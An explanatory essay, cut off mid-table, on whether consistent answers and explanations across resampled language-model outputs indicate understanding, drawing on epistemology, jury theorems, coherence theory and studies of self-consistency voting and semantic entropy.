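# Does a Consistent Explanation Show That a Language Model Understands?

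## What is measured, and what would count as understanding

A language model is a computer program that continues a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and users type a question and read the continuation as an answer. Most models also give reasons on request. Because the program picks its words partly at random, repeating a question can produce a different answer, or the same answer with different reasons. Researchers test models by asking a question many times, or in different words, and measuring how far the replies agree. If agreement showed which answers a model understands, it would be very useful to an overseer (the person or system that must decide whether to accept an answer), especially one who cannot check the answer directly. But replies can agree in several ways, and "understands" needs a definition.

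One question from school physics is whether humid air is heavier or lighter than dry air at the same temperature and pressure. It is lighter, and meteorologists at UW-Madison derive this from atomic weights. A water molecule weighs 18 units, a nitrogen molecule 28 and an oxygen molecule 32. At a given temperature and pressure, equal volumes of any gas hold the same number of molecules, so each added water molecule replaces a heavier one. Dry air averages about 29 units per molecule. If two molecules in every hundred are water, the average drops to about 28.8, and the air is a little under 1% lighter.

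Many people believe the opposite. In *Is the air really "heavy" on a humid summer day?*, Ackerman and Martin (2021) disputed baseball broadcasters' warnings that "heavy" summer air will keep home runs down. The explainer site HowStuffWorks attributes the mistake to the natural assumption that adding water adds weight.

### How a model produces an answer

Language models write one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, a 2026 paper, describes how each token is chosen. A neural network takes the question and any tokens the model has already written, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The system draws a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

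A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. In the formula that *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives, the system divides each logit z by T before applying softmax:

$$P_T(t_i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose the next token must be "lighter", "heavier" or "equal", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature (T) of 1, the chance of "lighter" is 67% and of "heavier" 24%. At T = 0.5 the chances are 87% and 12%, and at T = 2 they are 51% and 31%. At T = 0 the system always takes the top-scoring token, which in theory makes the output deterministic, as *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains.

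Changing the temperature does not change the ranking of the three words. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says, in nearly these words, that temperature alters how widely the system explores the probabilities but not what the model knows. Anyone can therefore raise agreement by lowering the temperature, so an agreement figure means little unless the temperature is reported with it. If "heavier" had been the top-scoring word, every run at T = 0 would have given that same wrong answer.

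Resampling means running the same model on the same prompt again, with this randomness in its word choice, to collect another answer. Each sample may include an explanation before or after the answer. Researchers call reasons that a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. These reasons can shape the answer because they are already in the text when the model reaches it. For example, a sample that has just listed the weights 18, 28 and 32 is more likely to end in "lighter". A justification comes after the answer. If the draw happened to yield "heavier", the model will probably go on to defend "heavier". A justification cannot have produced the answer it follows, although it may still correctly describe what did. Reasons that come first may also have had no influence on the answer. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led the model to its answer, and testing this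 requires separate experiments.

### Four things that can be stable

The simplest measure is answer agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer. If seven out of ten samples answer "lighter", agreement is 70%. This measure is often called self-consistency in papers.

Explanation agreement is how far the sampled explanations give the same reasons, whatever their wording. It is harder to measure, because a person or another program has to recognize, for example, that "water molecules displace heavier ones" and "18 is less than 29" give the same reason.

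Researchers can also track answers or explanations across paraphrases, which reword a question without changing its meaning or correct answer. For example, "Does a cubic metre of damp air weigh less than a cubic metre of dry air, all else equal?" is a paraphrase of a question about whether humid air is less dense than dry air, but "Why does the air feel so heavy on a muggy day?" is a different question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on the original wording, average accuracy over the paraphrases, and a strict accuracy that counts a question as correct only if the model gets every paraphrase right. A model that fails exactly one of ten paraphrases of every question has an average accuracy of 90% but a strict accuracy of zero.

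An explanation can also be checked against the model's later behaviour. A model that explains humid air by molecular weights ought to use them when the next question depends on them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) examines whether an explanation connects to the structure of a model's behaviour. It draws on Herrmann and Levinstein, who argued in 2025 that attributing a belief to a model requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and that a single verbal report is not enough. A model could give the same sound explanation in every sample, however the question is worded, and still never use it in later answers.

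Here are four invented sets of ten samples for the humid-air question. For simplicity, explanation agreement here is the share of samples that give the most common reason.

| Pattern | The ten samples | Answer agreement | Explanation agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with the right reason | "Lighter" ten times, always because water molecules displace heavier ones | 100% | 100% |
| Right, with clashing reasons | "Lighter" ten times: four cite molecular weights, three "it is warmer", three "vapour rises" | 100% | 40% |
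| Scattered | Five "lighter", four "heavier", one "no difference", with assorted reasons | 50% | 20% |
| Wrong, with the same wrong reason | "Heavier" ten times, always because "water has been added" | 100% | 100% |

The explanation "It is warmer" is wrong because the question holds temperature fixed. Warm air is less dense, with or without water in it, as Ackerman and Martin point out, but warmth cannot be the reason here. Anyone who counted only the answers would miss this mistake. The model that answers "heavier" ten times has the same two scores as the model that is right for the right reason, because a model's answers can agree and still be wrong. Its answer is a self-consistent error, meaning a wrong answer that a model repeats in every, or nearly every, sample.

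### When a right answer is lucky

Philosophers who study knowledge have a standard example of a belief that is true by luck. *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells it from Bertrand Russell. A woman looks at a clock that shows noon, and it is noon, but she is unaware that the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, yet she does not know the time. If she had looked ten minutes earlier, she would have been wrong.

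Under the safety condition, a person knows something only if she could not easily have believed it falsely. In Ernest Sosa's version, if she were to believe it, it would be true. Duncan Pritchard requires the belief to stay true in all very close possible situations, and in most other nearby ones, where she forms it in the same way. An error she might have made by some other method therefore does not count against her. Pritchard also lets luck come in degrees. Someone a sniper misses by a centimetre is luckier than someone he misses by a metre.

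Some definitions of knowledge allow for luck. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) applies philosophers' definitions to language models, and the least demanding one requires only a true belief, where belief means high confidence in one claim relative to competing claims. The woman with the stopped clock would meet this definition because her belief about the time happens to be true.

A model's correct answer is lucky if the model's understanding of the matter doesn't explain it, so that it could easily have been wrong. Each "lighter" in the scattered set is lucky in this sense, because another sample from the same prompt might well have been "heavier".

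Resampling will not catch every case. A stopped clock gives ten identical readings if you look at it ten times in a minute, and you can expose it only by looking at a different hour, when the right answer has changed. The right answer about humid air does not change. Necessary truths, such as those of mathematics, raise the same problem for philosophers. A belief counts as safe if it could not easily have been false, so a belief in a necessary truth is safe however foolishly somebody arrived at it. Pritchard's remedy is to look at what else the same method would have led the person to believe. In the encyclopedia's example, Pat draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is on them. One card gives Pat the true belief that oranges are fruits, and the next gives Pat the false belief that America is a province of Australia. *Pritchard’s Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that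 the remedy fails as a theory of knowledge, but it still seems sound to test models by asking neighbouring questions. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) rests on a similar idea, and distinguishes a structured belief, which stays coherent across related questions, from an isolated memorised fact.

Pritchard himself doubts that a good record is enough. *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) describes a parachute that is reliable because it opens 99% of the time, but unsafe because it very nearly fails on every jump. Likewise, a person who concludes from the long odds that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she does not know that it has lost. He thinks generative AI is similar because it is usually accurate but indifferent to truth, and so always liable to go wrong in surprising ways. If he is right, a hundred correct samples out of a hundred establish only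 that the model is correct with high frequency.

Applied strictly, this standard doesn't distinguish between answers. At any temperature above zero, softmax gives every token some probability, so a wrong answer is always possible, however unlikely, even for two plus two. Many systems also discard the least probable tokens before sampling. On the strict reading, that setting alone could turn an unsafe answer into a safe one, with no change to the model. It is more useful to treat luck as a matter of degree, so that a right answer counts as luckier the more often the model goes wrong across resamples, paraphrases and neighbouring questions.

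### Understanding as an ability

A person can know that humid air is lighter than dry air without understanding why. The philosopher Alison Hills, in "Understanding Why" (2016), describes the difference as one of cognitive control, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) summarises her case. Somebody can accept on another person's word that giving to charity is right *because* we owe help to the very needy, with only a vague sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. That person can't work with the connection and draw a variety of inferences from it. Stephen Grimm, another philosopher in the entry, adds that a person who understands a system can answer what-if questions about how a change in one part will alter the others. Car mechanics show both abilities when they make sense of an engine they have never seen.

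On this account, understanding is the ability to explain, to draw further conclusions and to answer what-if questions. All of these are easy to test with humid air. Replacing the added water vapour with carbon dioxide, whose molecules weigh 44, would make the air heavier, while methane, at 16, would make it lighter. Adding water vapour to a tank of pure hydrogen, whose molecules weigh 2, would make the gas heavier. A model that has only memorised "moist means lighter" will get the hydrogen case wrong. A model whose rule is "adding something adds weight" will get the carbon dioxide and hydrogen cases right by luck, but will get the methane case wrong.

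Some philosophers deny that needing abilities makes understanding special. Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge takes abilities too. For example, I know that a traffic light is red only if I would have got the colour right in similar situations. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved "especially unspecial". These philosophers dispute the claim that understanding is a distinct state of mind, but their objection doesn't undermine the tests.

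A second dispute, over whether understanding tolerates luck, bears more directly on models. Hills and Pritchard think it tolerates some. On their view, if a dozen sources give false accounts of why a house burned down and I happen to consult the only honest one, I may understand the fire without strictly knowing its cause. Grimm and Khalifa disagree. If Hills and Pritchard are right, a model that learned the correct account of humid air from the one good page among many bad ones could still understand it. This kind of luck concerns how the model acquired its explanation, which is different from giving a lucky answer that could easily have come out wrong when somebody asked.

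None of these tests requires deciding whether models have minds. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) imagines a chatbot that outperforms people at every task, supposedly without any inner experience, and asks the reader whether it understands. Readers who answer no hold that understanding requires consciousness, so no number of correct answers about gases will change their minds. Pritchard is similarly firm that generative AI only mimics reasoning. People who disagree about whether models understand can still agree on whether a given model answers the methane question correctly.

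Chacón Sartori (2026) takes this functional approach in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*. He calls an explanation coherent if its steps fit together, and grounded if the cause it names matches what measurements show. He treats competence separately, as whether the chosen action works. In his experiments on compiler optimisation (adjusting how software translates code for a machine), models often chose effective actions while naming the wrong mechanism. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines a domain as a set of questions. One of its requirements for understanding a domain is an average score above a pass mark such as 0.7. It also gives a good reason to care about explanations, since an explanation in effect answers many similar questions that nobody asked, and a tester can then ask those questions.

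### Scoring a signal of correctness

Researchers often compare signals such as answer agreement by their AUROC, the chance that a signal scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if a model gives three right answers, with agreement of 100%, 90% and 60%, and two wrong ones, with 70% and 40%, there are six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in five of them (the exception is 60% against 70%), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

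Adding "humid air is heavier", which the model gave in ten samples out of ten, creates three new pairs. The right answer scores lower in two of them and ties in the third. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC falls to 5.5/9, or 0.61. This single self-consistent error removes two-thirds of the signal's advantage over guessing.

A signal is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that four in five answers scored 80% are right. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all leaves it unchanged but ruins the calibration. Conversely, a model that is right on 70% of questions could attach "70%" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its scores wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to reject. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* cites 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues in which models could often estimate how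 likely they were to be right, but also a 2025 finding by Freedman and Toni that the confidence models report breaks basic rules of probability. Answer agreement has no built-in calibration either, since it changes with the sampling temperature. Checking a signal by AUROC or calibration also requires an answer key, which an overseer lacks on the questions where the signal would help most.

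## What agreement between samples can show in theory

An overseer without an answer key still has one reason to trust agreement. Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so sources that make mistakes independently tend to give different wrong answers. If two of them give the same answer, it is probably right.

A short calculation shows how much this can be worth. Suppose a question has k possible answers, and each of two sources gives the right one with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. Both are right with probability r², and both give the same wrong answer with probability (1 − r)²/(k − 1). If they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore

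$$\frac{r^2}{r^2 + (1-r)^2/(k-1)}$$

With four options and two sources that are each right half the time, agreement raises the chance that their answer is right from 50% to 75%. With a thousand possible answers, two sources that are each right only one time in ten reach 92.5% when they agree. If both guess blindly, so that r = 1/k, the formula still gives 1/k, so agreement doesn't make their answer more likely to be right. The argument depends on errors being independent and scattered across the wrong answers, and on sources doing better than chance.

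### Juries and witnesses

The Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem of this kind about juries in 1785. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) state it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* for a majority vote between two alternatives. If every juror is right with the same probability, above one half, and jurors are right or wrong independently of each other, then larger juries do better than smaller ones and their chance of error shrinks towards zero. When each juror is right 60% of the time, a jury of 11 reaches the right verdict about 75% of the time and a jury of 101 about 98%. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, larger juries do worse, and the jury of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

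The American philosopher C. I. Lewis made a similar argument about witnesses in 1946 (reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*). He imagined several unreliable people independently telling the same story. No single report deserves much belief, but a false witness could have told any of a vast number of stories, so "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". Lewis thought each witness still needed a little credibility to begin with. In 1985, Laurence BonJour disagreed, because he thought enough agreement between independent witnesses could make a story believable even if none of them had any credibility alone.

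In probability theory, as philosophers usually apply it here, Lewis was right. Write A for the story and E₁ and E₂ for two reports of it. If the reports have no bearing on each other once one knows whether A is true, Bayes's theorem gives

$$\frac{P(A\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\neg A\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid A)}{P(E_1\mid \neg A)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid A)}{P(E_2\mid \neg A)}$$

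Each of the last two fractions compares how likely a witness is to tell this story if it is true with how likely he is to tell it if it is false. If a witness's word is no evidence, his fraction is 1, and multiplying by 1 leaves the odds unchanged, no matter how many such witnesses there are. Michael Huemer argued this in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. But if each witness's fraction is 2, ten witnesses multiply the odds by 1,024.

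Not everyone accepts the proof as a refutation of BonJour. Huemer himself later decided that its conditions misdescribe both independence and lack of credibility. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, re-examines the dispute using Paul Thagard's model of explanatory coherence, which doesn't use probabilities in this way. These replies may successfully defend coherence as an account of what justifies a belief. But an overseer wants to know how probable it is that an answer is right, and witnesses who are individually worthless don't help with that even when they agree.

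Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, describe the conditions sources must meet for their agreement to be evidence. In their example, one witness to a murder reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together, but this should not persuade anyone if the witnesses have conferred, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it. Agreement would also add no support if the witnesses chose what to report by flipping coins. If the witnesses always told the truth, their agreement would be unnecessary, because one could believe each of them separately.

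For n independent witnesses who all report the same thing, Bovens and Hartmann's formula reduces to

$$P^* = \frac{a}{a + (1-a)x^n}$$

where a is the probability of the claim before any report, and x is how often a witness makes the report when it is false divided by how often he makes it when it is true. Take a claim with a starting probability of 25%, such as one of four options, and let x be one half. Ten independent witnesses raise the probability to 99.7%. If all ten are repeating a single observation, nine of the reports add nothing and the correct figure is the one for a single witness, 40%.

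### One model, many samples

Samples from a language model are independent in one sense, because nothing in one sample affects the next. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this on logs from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model. The logs covered five sessions, and in each session the model attempted 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each. For a fixed problem, they estimated the correlation between attempts at about 0.0007, practically zero. When they pooled the 500 problems, the correlation between two attempts at the same problem was 0.40.

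Both figures are right, but they apply to observers who know different things. The samples are independent given the model and the prompt, so someone who knows how often the model solves this particular problem learns nothing about one attempt from another. For an overseer who doesn't know that rate, the attempts aren't independent, because a wrong one is a sign that the problem is hard for this model and that the others are probably wrong too.

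Juries have the same difficulty. As Dietrich and Spiekermann point out, a secret ballot stops jurors from copying each other but doesn't make their votes independent, because they have all heard the same testimony. A convincing liar can mislead most of the jury. A theorist can restore independence by looking only at cases with exactly the same evidence. But when that evidence is misleading, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, so Condorcet's other condition fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann prefer a theorem that lets jurors be incompetent on some evidence, as long as they are competent more often than not. Under this theorem, larger juries still do better, but even a very large one is right only about as often as the shared evidence points towards the truth.

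With samples from one model, everything is shared except the random draws. A vote over many samples therefore settles on whatever answer this model most often gives to this prompt. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) puts a bound on how quickly that happens. If there are m possible answers, and the most common leads the runner-up by a margin of γ, then a vote over K samples returns the most common answer with probability of at least

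$$1-(m-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

Suppose a model answers the humid-air question with "heavier" 60% of the time, "lighter" (the correct answer) 30% and "no difference" 10%. The margin between the top two answers is 0.3, so a vote over 100 samples returns "heavier" at least 97.8% of the time, and a vote over 200 at least 99.9%. Voting therefore makes a model that is right 30% of the time almost always wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) uses "backfire" for cases where voting lowers accuracy in this way. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the vote as a "mode amplifier" (the mode is the most common answer), because voting removes random variation between samples but not systematic bias.

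The field's terminology can obscure this. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) presents repeated sampling as a way to estimate the "true answer distribution", where "true" refers to the model's own tendencies. Similarly, a pollster who interviews ten thousand people instead of a hundred gets a more exact figure for what share of people think humid air is heavy, but learns nothing more about whether it is.

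Still, scattered errors help the vote reach the right answer. In Bay and Yearick's logs, the vote settled after about 64 attempts and was then correct on 45% of the problems. The model gave the correct answer in more than half of its attempts on only 20% of the problems. On the other 25% that the vote got right, the correct answer won without a majority because the wrong attempts were spread over many different answers. The model was tiny by current standards, so the exact percentages matter little. Althoubi (2026) found in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that a model's wrong answers coincide more often when its reasoning mode is on, so an overseer cannot count on errors to scatter.

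Some methods compare answers that lack even the limited independence of separate runs. To reduce computing time, a developer can extract a provisional answer at several points in one chain of thought and stop when these answers agree. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that successive answers share most of their reasoning, so if that reasoning is wrong, they are all wrong. Their agreement indicates only that the answer has stopped changing within that chain of thought.

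### A hundred questions

An invented example shows which mistakes agreement removes. A model answers 100 questions with four options each. It understands 60 and answers them correctly. It guesses at random on 25 and gets 6.25 of them right on average. On the other 15, a fixed misconception leads it to a wrong answer.

An overseer now samples each question several times and keeps the answer only if agreement is high. Suppose the probability of high agreement is 0.95 when the model understands the question, 0.95 when it holds a misconception about it, and 0.05 when it guesses. The 0.05 is realistic because if five samples pick among four options at random, at least four of them match about 6% of the time. When guesses match, they are correct one time in four.

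| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Understood, right | 60 | 57 |
| Guessed, right | 6.25 | 0.31 |
| Guessed, wrong | 18.75 | 0.94 |
| Misconception, wrong | 15 | 14.25 |
| Answers kept | 100 | 72.5 |
| Accuracy | 66% | 79% |
| Lucky answers, as a share of correct ones | 9.4% | 0.5% |
| Misconceptions, as a share of errors | 44% | 94% |

The overseer has removed more than half of the errors by giving up 27.5 answers, only three of which the model understood. Almost none of the remaining answers are due to luck. Nearly all the remaining errors are misconceptions, which look exactly like answers the model understands.

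The same kind of fraction that settled the dispute between Lewis and BonJour explains the result. High agreement is 19 times as likely when the model understands a question as when it guesses (0.95 divided by 0.05), so the odds of understanding against guessing rise from 2.4 to 1 to about 46 to 1. High agreement is equally likely with understanding and with a misconception, so the odds of understanding against a misconception stay at 4 to 1. Taking more samples would help the filter separate understanding from guessing, but even a perfect filter would keep all 60 understood answers and all 15 misconceptions, for an accuracy of 80%. As a two-valued signal (kept or dropped), agreement has an AUROC of about 0.71 here, compared with 0.91 if there were no misconceptions.

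Now swap two of the numbers, so that the model understands 15 questions and holds misconceptions about 60. The overseer sees the same pattern of agreement and again keeps 72.5 answers, but accuracy is now 21% before the filter and 20% after it. She could not find out which of the two models she had by drawing more samples. She needs some questions whose answers she knows, preferably from the same field, to measure how often the model's firm answers are wrong. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* also concludes that agreement cannot replace calibration against known answers.

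Real questions don't divide neatly into three groups. A model may half-understand a topic and answer correctly 70% of the time, and a misconception may produce the same wrong answer in only 60% of samples. A strict threshold would reject some of those less consistent wrong answers, but it would also reject correct answers that the model gives just as inconsistently. Experiments are needed to find out how many errors are consistent enough to pass the threshold.

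### Agreement on reasons

Explanations contain more detail than option letters, and agreement on a detailed claim is more striking. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) compares two witnesses who both name Steve as a robber with two who both say that it was Steve, Martin or David. Each pair agrees completely, so both get the maximum score of 1 on a measure that divides the probability that both statements are true by the probability that at least one is. Tomoji Shogenji's measure instead divides the probability that both are true by the product of their separate probabilities. With 12 equally likely suspects, the witnesses who name Steve score 12 on this measure and the other two score 4.

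Guesses are less likely to match if they must include a reason. Two blind guesses among four options match one time in four. If each guess also includes a reason, picked at random from ten equally plausible ones for that option, both answer and reason match only one time in 40. A model with no idea of the answer may also favour one option. If it chooses the third option 90% of the time, whatever the question, ten samples will all agree 35% of the time. Their explanations will probably still differ, because the habit alone doesn't give the model a particular reason for choosing that option.

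Suppose the overseer of the 100 questions keeps an answer only if the reasons agree as well, and 0.2% of guesses pass this stricter test. Some sound answers will fail it because a model may have several good reasons for the same conclusion, so assume the pass rate drops to 85% for both understood questions and misconceptions. Of the answers kept, 80% are correct, up from 79%. Lucky guesses make up about 0.02% of the correct answers, and misconceptions make up 99.7% of the errors.

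Agreement on reasons does not help rule out a shared misconception, because a misconception usually comes with its own reason, such as "water has been added" for the belief that humid air is denser than dry air. Lewis's argument required the truth to be the only likely explanation for the agreement, and a common misconception is another. A detailed wrong reason does give a reader more to check, but one explanation is enough for that, and reading nine more like it does not help further.

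Even for ruling out luck, detail helps only if a guessing model's reasons vary. Bay and Yearick measure the variety of answers by an "effective number", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. Four equally common answers have an effective number of 4, but if one answer takes 90% of the draws, the number is about 1.2. In their logs, the median problem had an effective number of about 13 across 256 attempts. The same measure works for reasons too. If a model falls back on one stock reason for whatever option it has picked, its reasons have an effective number close to 1, however many others it could have given. Justifications are especially susceptible to this because the model writes them when it already has the answer.

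The sampled reasons could also be scored on how well they fit together as a story. Olsson notes, however, that a well-composed novel may be more coherent than reality. He has also proved, as have Bovens and Hartmann in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, even if the sources are independent, partly reliable and otherwise alike. Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses two sets of three claims. One set is more probable when the sources are poor and the other when they are good, so any fixed ranking of the two by coherence is wrong at some level of reliability. Still, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computer simulations by Angere indicate that, on almost all the established measures, the more coherent set is usually also the more probable one. Coherence would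 therefore be a useful hint if the sources are independent.

### Confidence in people

People seem to judge their own answers by a similar kind of agreement. In the 1970s, the psychologist Asher Koriat asked people to guess the meanings of words in languages they had never heard. They did slightly better than chance, at 58%, and were more often right when they felt more confident. He then repeated the study with many words that most people guess wrongly. This time, people were more confident when they chose the popular answer, whether or not it was right.

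In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) tested the idea on general knowledge. He gave 41 students 105 two-option questions, many of them misleading, and asked how confident they were in each answer, from 50% to 100%. On the 35 questions where a clear majority chose the right answer, confidence correlated positively with correctness (0.47). On the 13 where a clear majority chose the wrong answer, the correlation was −0.24, so students tended to be more confident when they were wrong. They got 23% of those 13 questions right, but their confidence averaged 69%.

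After a short break, the students answered all the questions again. They repeated correct answers more often than wrong ones on the questions that most people got right, but repeated wrong answers more often on the misleading questions. Their original confidence had averaged 72.5% in the answers they later repeated and 56.4% in those they changed.

Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, explains this as a kind of sampling. A person answering a question thinks of several considerations, chooses the option that most of them favour, and feels confident to the extent that they agree. Confidence therefore tracks how likely the person is to make the same choice again. Because people draw on much the same pool of considerations, an answer that one person gives consistently is usually the one most others give. Koriat and Adiv (2015) review evidence for this pattern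 from several domains. Confidence is a good guide to the truth when the popular answer is correct, as it usually is in ordinary life.

Koriat deliberately chose misleading questions, so 13 in 105 can't be used to estimate how often a consensus is wrong. The students may also have remembered their first answers when they saw the questions again, whereas a model has no memory of its earlier samples.

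## Experiments that resample answers

Researchers first asked a model the same question dozens of times and counted how often each answer came up in order to get more accurate answers. They later tested whether they could use those counts to tell which individual answers to trust.

### Voting over chains of thought

In early 2022, people usually had a model solve a word problem by writing one chain of thought at a temperature of zero, and they accepted the answer at the end. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed sampling many chains of thought instead. The user prompts the model with a few worked examples so that it reasons before it answers, then samples repeatedly at a temperature above zero (40 times in the paper). A program then returns the most common answer without using the reasoning.

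In one of Wang and colleagues' problems, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. At a temperature of zero, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled chain subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both reached the correct answer, 25. Wang and colleagues expected this to happen often for a reason similar in form to Lewis's argument about witnesses: sound reasoning can take different routes to the same answer, whereas mistakes are less likely to coincide.

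Voting raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. All four models in the study improved, though the weakest, UL2-20B, only went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten samples gave most of the benefit. Weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to that chain of reasoning gave PaLM only 59.9%. Adjusting the probabilities for length made them nearly equal across chains, so the weighted vote then did about as well as the plain one, at 74.1%.

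Wang and colleagues also found that agreement was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested treating low agreement as a warning that the answer is unreliable. Many later systems use agreement this way. But the vote gives every sample equal weight, however good or bad its reasons are. In one sample, for example, PaLM correctly answered that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but cited slightly inaccurate population figures.

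### Grouping answers by meaning

A program can easily match numbers or option letters, but a model may word the same open-ended answer in many ways. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore compared answers by meaning. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random draw. For example, a model asked to name the target of the drug sotorasib may answer "KRAS G12C", which is correct, in some samples and "KRAS G12D" in others, so it is right only by luck.

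Their method draws ten answers at a temperature of 1. A language model then checks pairs of answers for entailment, meaning that if one answer is true, the other must be true too. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. The check takes the question into account, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" match as replies to a question about France's capital. The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

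$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Here p_c is the probability that an answer falls into group c. The full version calculates p_c by adding up the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in that group. A simpler version, for models whose developers don't release these probabilities, uses the group's share of the samples and performs about as well.

Here is an invented case of ten replies to the humid-air question, all worded differently.

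| Group | Examples | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | "Lighter", "It weighs less than dry air", and four more | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Heavier | "Damp air weighs more", and two more | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| No difference | "They weigh the same" | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.90. A program that compared only the wording would find ten different answers and compute an entropy of 2.30, the highest possible for ten samples. The semantic entropy would be zero if all ten replies meant "lighter" or if all ten meant "heavier".

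Grouping can separate answers that agree. When asked what year the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model gave "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a good answer as doubtful.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and arithmetic. They withheld the reference passages supplied with some questions because the models made too few mistakes when given them. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed over wordings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. These figures count every kind of mistake, including those the method was not meant to detect, such as misconceptions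 learned from the training data. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this exception matters. They took a model's answer at a temperature of zero and drew 15 more samples at 0.5. If the answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they counted it as a self-consistent error. They then built two test sets of correct and wrong answers for each model, with as many wrong answers in one set as in the other. Every wrong answer in the first set was a self-consistent error, while those in the second varied between samples.

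For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on errors that repeated. Across four models and two sets of questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and from 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that repeated.

A score of about 0.5 or lower is almost guaranteed by the definition. An error that repeats in every sample has an entropy of about zero, so a correct answer can at best tie with it, and ranks below it if the correct answer's samples vary. Signals that don't use agreement also did worse, which is more informative. On the same model and questions, the score of a classifier trained to detect errors from the model's internal activity fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the score from asking the model whether its answer was true fell from 0.76 to 0.63. Firm errors are therefore hard to tell from correct answers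 even with access to the model's internals, though Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding readings from a second model.

They also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

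A separate experiment by IBM researchers found a similar result. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked each question from MMLU-Redux, a four-option test of general knowledge, ten times. Below, "firm" means that at least nine of the ten answers matched. The figures are rounded percentages of all questions.

| Model | Temperature | Firm, right | Varying, right | Varying, wrong | Firm, wrong |
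|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 58 | 7 | 14 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 43 | 21 | 29 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
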